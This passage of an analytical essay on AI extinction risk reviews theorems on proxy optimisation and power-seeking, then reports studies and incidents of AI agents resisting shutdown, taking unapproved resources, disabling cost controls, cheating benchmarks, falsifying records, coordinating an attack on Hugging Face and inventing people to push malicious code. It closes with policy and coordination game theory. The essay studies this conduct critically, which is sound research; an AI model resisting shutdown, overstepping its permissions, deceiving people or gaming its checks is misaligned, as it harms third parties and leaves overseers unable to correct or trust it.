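| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts with x at 1, it does good until x reaches 5 and harm after that, with no limit to how bad things get as y approaches zero. Its score rises the whole time, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these into the proxy. Whichever two they choose, optimisation eventually does more harm than good.

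Their main theorem gives the conditions for this. Let U(s) be the true value of a state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is physically possible. The central condition is that, for every level u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If so, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to any level one cares to name, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy escapes this guarantee.

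Small changes to the example show why both conditions matter. If the true value were x + y, every division of the 10 units would be worth 10, and the robot would do no harm by maximising x. If the logarithms stay but something keeps y from falling below 1, the true value never falls below 2.20 as the robot raises x from 5. A physical limit could do this, and so could a law that the robot had no way round.

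Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any improvement in the proxy is a real improvement. This is hard when nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. It would also prevent the robot from doing anything in the example, because every unit of x has to come from y.

The other remedy is for people to keep changing the proxy. At each stage they tell the robot to pursue whatever currently matters most to them, and they stop it or revise the goal before it goes too far. The proof that this works assumes that the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also remain able to change its goal. In the example, they can stop the robot at (5, 5) if they check it after every unit it moves, but if it moves almost nine units before they look, the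 true value is already −2.30.

### Goals pursued to the extreme

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out a claim about human extinction, which is not the same as "arbitrarily low value". Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The weak version of the paper's "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is that virtually any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, leads to human extinction.

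Kovarik and colleagues neither prove nor endorse the law, which remains a hypothesis. The argument they examine for it starts from the difficulty of specifying human values exactly, then moves to the informal case in which an AI takes apart the environment people live in. The argument also includes the claim that restrictions do not help, because a powerful enough AI could get round them by persuading people to act for it, copying itself, disabling the restriction or doing something nobody had foreseen.

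They warn that the weak law is about the limit of extreme optimisation. It gives no threshold above which a system becomes dangerous. Finding one would require a quantitative version of the law, which nobody has produced. A person could therefore accept the weak law and still think no AI will ever optimise hard enough for it to matter.

The paper's main contribution is a list of conditions that any model must meet to test the argument. It compares the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which a model with a stationary Moon cannot settle. Likewise, a model of extinction risk needs an outcome that represents extinction, an environment that the AI can take apart, and at least one way for the AI to get around restrictions. It also can't treat "happiness" or "harm" as basic features of the world, because the dispute is partly about whether anyone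 can specify such things.

The existing theorems fall short of this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the things people value as the basic variables of their model. The case of stopping or continuing includes no outcome in which humanity dies. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met all the conditions would be too complicated to solve, and that an experiment might require building the dangerous system. If they are right, the lack of a proof of danger is poor evidence of safety. They leave open whether researchers could split the problem into parts and study each separately.

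Updating the goal may not solve the problem, because an AI that learns continually from human feedback may in effect be maximising long-term human approval, which is itself a proxy.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. The theorem about shutdown falls well short of the strongest claim. This seems to me his best objection, and the gap Turner and colleagues leave to conjecture is an example of it.

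Another objection is that designers do not pick a reward function at random from all the rearrangements the theorem counts. Thorstad observes that most things a person could do to an old lady are immoral, but a decent person is still unlikely to mug her. Turner and colleagues had already accepted that designers will try to specify a good reward, but they suspect that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem does not measure how hard it is.

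The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the agent in the earlier example has five Dreamland outcomes instead of one stopped outcome, then by the same reasoning entering Dreamland is optimal five times in eight.

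Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but that would mean there is an easy way to make AI systems retire quietly. Or they could answer that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so adding more of them changes nothing. The second answer is more plausible, but it requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the counting argument was appealing because it didn't require that.

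Thorstad also objects that agents in the models are wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against it. He notes that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. This objection is weaker, because a system can know what people consider wrong without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis allows. Thorstad grants that understanding and motivation are different, but asks for an argument that the motivation will be missing, which is fair because developers try to train AI systems to have it.

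Finally, he thinks some of the modelled threats have simple fixes. Designers could have an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act whose probability falls below a threshold. But the estimate would be a proxy, so a strong optimiser could exploit its errors.

### Power without a known goal

Later philosophical work has examined how much of the idea is right. According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that, if we assume little about an AI's designers, we can conclude only that the AI will tend to preserve its options, keep its current aims and leave less to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce the AI's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

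Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that Gallow and Thorstad show that the claim of convergent power-seeking lacks support but do not claim to refute it. In his own model, which is more general than the earlier ones, an agent maximises expected utility as it moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws the utility of each outcome at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any pattern of preferences except complete indifference. A means is convergent if it is rational for most goals drawn in this way.

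Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth in it, but may not predict much. One often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an AI might be able to gain influence over either shipping or newspapers. Which gives it more power depends on what it is trying to do, so a general tendency to seek power does not predict its choice.

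The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can get the one it prefers, whatever that is. This helps the pessimists, who fear that situation most. But it also means the theorem is most informative about an AI that is already close to being able to take over. Whether any AI will get that close depends on the first-mover premise and on how much intelligence is worth, and Tarsney's model covers neither.

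Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he is sceptical of the usual arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so. He does not defend the whole case for catastrophe, partly because he thinks it is unclear how hard alignment will be.

### Designs that optimise less

One way to avoid choosing the very best option by a flawed measure is to build a satisficer, a system that accepts any option that is good enough. The term goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. In the example with x and y, a satisficer that accepts any x of at least 6 could choose (6, 4), where the true value is 3.18, close to the maximum. But (9.99, 0.01) also meets its standard. Satisficing removes the reason to go to extremes but doesn't rule them out, so the result depends a good deal on how the system picks among acceptable options.

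A quantiliser, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with this by choosing at random. It starts from a range of ordinary actions, for example those that a person might take, with a probability for each. It ranks them by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one in proportion to the original probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If the ordinary actions have an expected harm of c, it follows that

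expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ c/q.

Suppose a person's choice would lead to disaster one time in a million. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% would lead to disaster at most one time in 10,000. Designers can control how strongly the system optimises by setting q, the fraction it picks from. Picking from the top 1/1,024 gives at least 10 bits of optimisation power by Yudkowsky's definition, if the original probabilities are used as the measure over outcomes.

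In the example with x and y, suppose every value of x between 0 and 10 is equally likely to begin with. A quantiliser that keeps the top tenth then picks a value between 9 and 10, and the true value is about 1.25 on average. Picking at random from the whole range does better, with an average of about 2.61, but a maximiser with the same proxy would push the true value down without limit.

The guarantee is only as good as the starting range of actions, and it weakens as q shrinks and the system becomes more capable. The risk also adds up over repeated decisions, so a bound of one in 10,000 per decision allows an average of one disaster in 10,000 decisions. A company that wants results far beyond what people can achieve may find a quantiliser too cautious, and one developer's choice to use a quantiliser does not prevent others from building less cautious systems.

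Still, these designs show that the worst results apply only to systems that keep optimising a flawed goal, not to every capable system, and the amount of harm depends on where the system stops. In the example, stopping at x = 6 is very different from stopping at x = 9.99. A theorem about the limit does not establish which of these points a real AI would reach, how long it would take, or how likely anyone is to build one that gets there. Answering those questions requires evidence about actual systems and about how quickly people can intervene.

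## What AI systems have been observed to do

An unbounded optimiser keeps optimising after it has met any ordinary target. Researchers can look for this in a language model by giving it a target it can reach and watching what it does afterwards.

### Running past a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, a model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step the model chose how much to add. It earned a point for each unit added, but once the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps. Both mostly succeeded, and when the quantity was too high they waited for it to fall.

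When they had two quantities to manage, both models tended to push one far beyond its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one trial GPT-4o mini was adding more than 300 units a step by the end, and it finished 10,978 above a target of 100. In another task, the models could divide up to 10 units a step between two totals, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, then put everything into one total from step 11 and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved the results, but the failures still occurred.

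This behaviour lost the model points, though it looks a lot like the paperclip story. In a single step near the end of its worst trial, GPT-4o mini gained 325 points for adding 325 units and lost about 110,000 for overshooting. A maximiser of the score would have stopped adding long before. Pihlakas and Kuriakose built the tasks so that running away always loses points, and they offer several possible explanations, including that the model was copying the pattern of its own recent answers or falling back on a habit of treating more as better. When the task was to harvest a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini settled into a repetitive cycle and took too little, which fits copying better than a tendency to take more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the failures by hand and give no overall rates, and both models are now old. Their results show that a model can run past a limit, but not that it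 was optimising anything when it did.

AI agents can also keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it has served its purpose. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents that spent some time on an instrumental goal and then had to return to their main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little after 64 steps on the instrumental goal, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Most of the drift was a failure to act, which is different from the accumulation of power that people fear.

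### Resisting shutdown

The best-known test of self-preservation gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. It counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

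Instrumental convergence predicts this result, since a model that has been shut down can't finish its problems. The prediction fits less well with the fact that the models disobeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally carry more authority than a user's message. A model weighing its survival against its orders would have no obvious reason to do this, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, also notes that the pattern is surprising. A follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed much of the resistance to ambiguous instructions, though this explanation is weakest for trials where the instruction was explicit.

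*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims: that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that some future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The maths test supports the first claim. It provides little evidence about the third, because little depended on whether the model answered a few more questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also suggests that most results from the less resistant models are evidence against widespread resistance.

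The goals in such tests are bounded too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with the search for language in apes, describes an experiment in which agents played chess against a much stronger program. They occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after researchers told them they could not win by normal play. Even when they cheated, their goal was only to win the game they were playing.

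### Taking resources

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence so far. It tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the required approval. In another, a cost-control system was about to end a training run, and the agent could disable the controls. Each task had eight variants, which differed, for example, in how clear the rules were and whether the official procedure could succeed.

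The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, the rate was 4 in 210. When the official procedure could not succeed, it rose to 37 in 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the task and less than 1% of the time if it did not.

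The agents chose means that served their ends, as instrumental convergence would suggest, but they rarely broke rules, and they took little. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after trying the official procedure, and it took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

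### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate and went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

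Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks made impossible by faults that the benchmark's developers had not noticed. Within hours of making contact, they could produce the answers that the automated scorer required, but their written reasoning shows that they thought it would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company because they expected this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, as far as the investigators could tell. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

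The agents were also far better organised than in any of the laboratory tests. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to take part in experiments whose results would help the group. Many worked on ways to falsify the records of what they had done. The numbers are estimates, because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the activity was also missing from their data.

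### The UK institute's runs

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a simulated hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

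In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks it did so to complete its task. In some runs, an error in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. No agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

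AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the transcript, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays. Three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. AISI edited the summary of earlier work given to the model so that it described the target as a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model agreed that it would, then went ahead. It also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and it does look like more than confusion, because the error always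 favours carrying on.

### Instrumental goals or learned tactics

These incidents fit instrumental convergence well. The agents' task was only to pass a test, but they found allies, gathered information about the scorer and hid what they were doing, all without being asked, because these things seemed to help. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), calls this "genie behavior". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot". When her piece was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader commented that the problem might simply be that the system was trying very hard to finish its task. That is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since the theory doesn't require the system to want power for its own sake.

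*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, offers a less alarming explanation. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They say the agents had learned their tactics from human writing and from training, which rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The writers compare the incidents to test flights, which push a prototype until something breaks.

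Other evidence supports part of this account. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. Some misbehaviour has no obvious connection with power. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this came from training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. A model that picks up odd habits in training would produce incidents like these whether or not it was pursuing a goal.

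The essay is persuasive about security, but its point about volition is irrelevant, because an optimisation process, as Yudkowsky defined it, needs no will, and an agent can use a learned tactic as a means to an end. Training that rewards undetected cheating could be how a system comes to pursue its goals by harmful means. How general the behaviour is remains in dispute. Better training and security should remove most of the problem if the agents learned a set of hacking tactics, but if they learned to look for whatever works, blocking one tactic may only lead them to another.

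### What would tell the readings apart

Persistence across tasks would be one sign of a general tendency, but the evidence so far is mixed. Mythos 5 was extremely persistent once it had begun its attack, but that was a single task, and in *Instrumental Choices* three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The learned-tactics account would be much harder to defend if agents not trained in hacking behaved similarly in very different work.

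The growth claim would have stronger support if an AI system accumulated more resources than its task needed, but GLM-5.1 took only the credits it was missing. In the most worrying report, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times, says that after the Hugging Face attack the agents came back and took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. METR's inquiry did not cover that episode, and OpenAI describes its models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. Even a large seizure of computers would not settle whether the growth claim is true if the agents took them over only to pass the test.

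A third sign would be a goal that outlasts the episode. One of Mythos 5's agents left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, but those agents were working on the same challenge. In the Hugging Face case, an agent took over from the one that had set up the message board, but it had the same task. The work continued from one agent to the next, but nothing suggests that any agent still had the goal after the evaluation ended.

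Neither incident shows what the agents would have done after succeeding, because those with impossible tasks could not succeed. Such a task has a bounded goal, but the agent never reaches it, so more resources seem worth having for as long as the run lasts. An agent with a bounded goal it cannot reach may therefore behave just like one with an unbounded goal. A better test would give capable agents a hard but achievable task, leave spare resources within reach, and see whether they stop once they have succeeded.

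### Finding and stopping the agents

People discovered both incidents, but they clearly stopped only one. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within about an hour. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The attack had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why they ended.

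People could still end the runs, which is reassuring. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output does nothing until a program executes it, so whoever controls the program can stop the model. But they have to notice that something is wrong while they still control the program. In the sabotage exercises that *The Law of Stop* describes, models got past human overseers as much because the overseers had become trusting and inattentive as because the models were skilful. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might have written a more convincing message to the maintainer or drawn less attention to itself. AISI is adding better monitoring, which would make this harder. People eventually discovered both incidents, though, so these cases can't show how often agents do such things unnoticed.

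Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those of Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the main cause, good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence of how the same model would behave elsewhere, and the problem could grow as models get better at recognising tests.

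## Whether politics is futile if the argument is right

If the growth claim is true, the first sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goal would overwhelm everyone. Whether politics could still prevent that depends on how many people would have to cooperate, and for how long. Yudkowsky (2006), in *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, the Chinese version of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sets out the reasoning behind much of the later pessimism.

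### Plans that need one group, most people or everyone

The chapter sorts plans for reducing a risk by how much cooperation they need. A local plan needs one group with enough talent, determination and money. A majoritarian plan needs most members of a large existing body, such as a country's voters, its legislature or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous plan needs everyone, so a single person or small group can wreck it by refusing.

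Yudkowsky dismisses unanimous plans as unworkable, though people still propose them. Majoritarian plans sometimes work, but they take decades and depend on luck. He warns that history books mostly record the movements that had an effect and omit the far larger number that failed. Local plans are usually the most realistic, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing politics worldwide.

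In his account, what AI is capable of determines which kind of plan could work ("Friendly" is his word for a well-motivated AI).

| What is true of AI | Plan that could work |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from the rest | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI working with people can hold off any number of hostile ones | Local, and fairly easy |
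| The first AI past some threshold can destroy humanity if it is hostile, or protect it from later AIs if it is Friendly | Local, but extremely difficult |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous |

A majoritarian plan could work only in a world like the one before nuclear and biological weapons, when people who broke the rules could do harm but could not end civilisation. In such a world, laws would be useful. A government could require researchers to publish their plans for keeping AI Friendly, or punish those whose systems did damage, and the policy would still work if a few people broke the rules. Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in AI capability was more likely, so he concentrated on getting the first AI right.

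If safety depends on every developer cooperating, the situation is hopeless. People keep building AI systems, none of which can prevent the next, and one bad system is enough for disaster. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. Developers might agree to build only "capped" AIs, which choose not to grow beyond a fixed point. But if capped AIs can neither defeat uncapped ones nor prevent anyone from building them, they make no difference. Yudkowsky considers this balance of abilities unlikely, and thinks that is fortunate.

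A majoritarian plan therefore works only if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. He argues that this depends on the nature of the possible AI designs, which people can no more choose than the speed of light. He reasons similarly that, for technology in general, local effort can speed up a good technology, slowing a dangerous one takes a majority that is hard to assemble, and halting it tends to require a unanimity that nobody can achieve. So even in 2006 he considered slowing AI difficult but not impossible.

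### Dealing with the machine and dealing with its builders

People who call politics futile may mean that nobody can bargain with the finished system, or that nobody can stop every builder. Others may think that politics would achieve something, but less than the same effort would in technical work.

The growth claim does support pessimism about bargaining. In the chapter, Yudkowsky says a safety plan must not assume that programmers can monitor an AI against its will, rewrite it or threaten it with superior military force. He imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and so does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials that arrive. About a week later it has the beginnings of its own molecular machinery. He admits he made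 up the details, but no parliament could respond to anything that fast.

If the finished system would move too fast for politics, that is a reason for governments to act before anyone finishes it. A parliament can start years earlier by dealing with the people who want to build the system, who have offices, bank accounts and electricity bills. Governments already do this with floods when they decide whether a company may build a dam above a town.

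However, the line between before and after may be hard to see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped several days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems, and a more capable system might exist for months before its makers understood what they had. There would then be less time for politics than there appeared to be, and rules would need to apply during development as well as at release.

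### How much difference one builder makes

It is probably true that nobody can stop every builder for ever. How much this matters depends on how likely each one is to cause a disaster. Suppose there are n projects, each with a chance p of causing a global catastrophe in any year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of getting through T years safely is

(1 − p)^(nT).

If p is 1%, this gives:

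| Projects | Safe after 10 years | Safe after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 1 | 90% | 61% |

Nobody knows the real value of p, so the numbers are only an illustration. A treaty that cut ten projects to two would fail as a unanimous plan, because two defectors would remain, but it would still raise the chance of a safe decade from 37% to 82%. Cutting the number of projects achieves nothing only if disaster is certain however many remain. It can achieve very little in less extreme cases, since going from 100 projects to 50 raises the chance of a safe decade from 0.004% to only 0.7%. The single-defector premise is therefore a reasonable approximation if there are a great many builders, but not if there are few.

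Yudkowsky could point to the 50-year column. He ends the chapter by arguing that humanity will last only if it reduces every existential risk almost to zero. The United States and Russia have avoided nuclear war, but sometimes narrowly, and he thinks people who handle risks no better than this might survive a decade or a century but not a million years. He is right if the yearly risk stays the same. If it starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the chance that the disaster never happens is about 82%.

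A technical solution could reduce the risk. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each year of finding one that ends the danger. With ten projects running, they find it before a disaster about 32% of the time, and with two projects about 71%, if a year with both a solution and a disaster counts as a disaster. But safety researchers may need advanced systems to study. If cutting the projects from ten to two also cuts the yearly chance of a solution from 5% to 1%, the success rate is 33%, almost the same as with ten projects. The value of restraint therefore depends on whether it slows the danger more than it slows the solution, and Yudkowsky's classes of plan do not settle that.

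Even if nature determines how much damage one AI could do, people have some influence over how many groups can build one. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected that number to become very large. He doubted that regulating supercomputers would help, since laptops eventually become as powerful as older supercomputers. States can guard plutonium and enriched uranium, but the raw material of AI was already in people's watches, phones and dishwashers. He thought that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, and would not need large, visible facilities such as isotope centrifuges.

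This has not been true so far at the frontier. *Extinction-level capitalism*, by the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, cites a Washington Post estimate of $700 billion for capital spending on AI in 2026. Few organisations can afford a noticeable share of that, and data centres are hard to hide. Yudkowsky may still turn out to be right if cheap computers can eventually do what now takes a data centre. But that would mean restraint gets harder with time, not that it was never possible.

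### Holding both plans to the same standard

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who feared AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman machine. When this proved very hard, she says, they rejected the alternative of not building a dangerous one, because persuading so many people seemed unrealistic. She isn't certain that any particular attempt to slow AI down would be wise, although her first guess is "probably". She is most confident that people should not demand an easy political plan while accepting enormous difficulties in a technical one.

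Yudkowsky compares the difficulty of raising a hundred million dollars with that of changing world politics, but raising the money does not make an AI Friendly. In the same chapter, he doubts that the money would even help much. He predicts that if the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI research, thousands of scientists would relabel their grant proposals and produce more noise than progress. The local plan he favours requires one group to succeed at its first attempt, before any less careful rival finishes. This may be easier than reaching an international agreement, but the cost of funding it is no evidence that it is.

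Technical work may still be the better use of some people's time. A gifted mathematician might contribute more to alignment than to a treaty, while a diplomat would probably contribute very little to alignment. This doesn't make politics futile, and each kind of work can make the other more valuable. Yudkowsky thought that useful researchers would need about ten years of training, and slower development would help provide that time. Grace points out that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of them well. Public opinion and relations between governments can also change in a year. She recalls how quickly people changed their minds in February 2020, as the Covid pandemic began.

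Grace also suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any nonzero force as if it were arbitrarily strong, though she admits this may be unfair. If commercial pressure favours dangerous AI, they assume that nothing can outweigh it. They count a temporary delay as no delay, and call a regulation worthless if it misses one project. The table of projects shows how large this error can be.

Yudkowsky's later statements, which Grace quotes, are a little more qualified. In 2022 he wrote that if all the powerful actors held back, it "just delays this time limit". He expected that two years after one actor became capable of destroying the world, five others would be too. A delay of that length is more than nothing, but whether it is worth the effort depends on what people do with it. Grace also doubts the estimate, because regulation and public distaste often slow things down by much more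 than a year or two.

She thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that everybody is tempted to break. People don't need a treaty to avoid eating sand, because nobody gains by eating it. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they admire them, because others would find it odd. Many countries could likewise restrict AI separately, because each government fears losing power to machines it can't control. The rules need not be well designed, since bad ones often slow industries down. She also lists valuable technologies, such as geoengineering, that people have held back over safety or ethics.

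### When a dangerous machine is worth building

Grace compares a machine that kills everyone, including its maker, to one that sprays filth in its user's eyes. People know how to build the second but have no reason to. If a superintelligence would almost certainly destroy the world, a well-informed company would gain nothing from building it first.

She uses a simple game between two players to show when this reasoning works. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. In the ordinary arms race, nobody dies. In a second version, everyone loses ten units if either player builds, and in a third this happens half the time. One player's payoffs are:

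| Game and choice | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race: build | −1 | 9 |
| Arms race: hold back | −10 | 0 |
| Certain disaster: build | −11 | −11 |
| Certain disaster: hold back | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of disaster: build | −6 | −1 |
| 50% chance of disaster: hold back | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, building is the better choice whatever the other player does, but if disaster is certain, holding back is always better. If there is a 50% chance of disaster, each player does best by matching the other, so two players who trust each other to hold back have no reason to build. Politics would then mainly have to provide reassurance, for example through inspections, which is easier than making people act against their own interests.

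Using the same payoffs, each player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, match the other player between 45% and 90%, and never build above 90%. These thresholds depend on payoffs that Grace admits she made up. If extinction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold drops from 45% to about 8%. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. So whether mutual restraint is stable may depend on small differences in what people believe and how much they care about everyone else.

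The upper threshold stays at 90%, which is bad news for anyone sure that a rival will build. The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger, so once one has started, the other might as well compete for the prize. In reality, two careless projects are probably more dangerous than one, which would lower the threshold.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what prevents an agreement in practice. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all lead AI companies and have all described AI as a huge risk to humanity. If they decided together that they wanted to pause, she asks, would they really fail to persuade the others they needed, or to find a way to enforce the pause? China's leader would also have to agree, and she asks whether the obstacle is that none of them has his phone number.

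The essay is short and mostly asks questions, but the questions are useful because people often say "arms race" instead of giving an explanation. There are plausible answers. Investors might replace a chief executive who stopped competing, inspectors would need a way to detect secret training runs, and a newcomer could catch up during the pause. Some of the four may also think the danger is real but that they are the best people to face it. These obstacles are serious, but contracts, laws and treaties exist to deal with obstacles of this kind.

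### What pessimists can still argue

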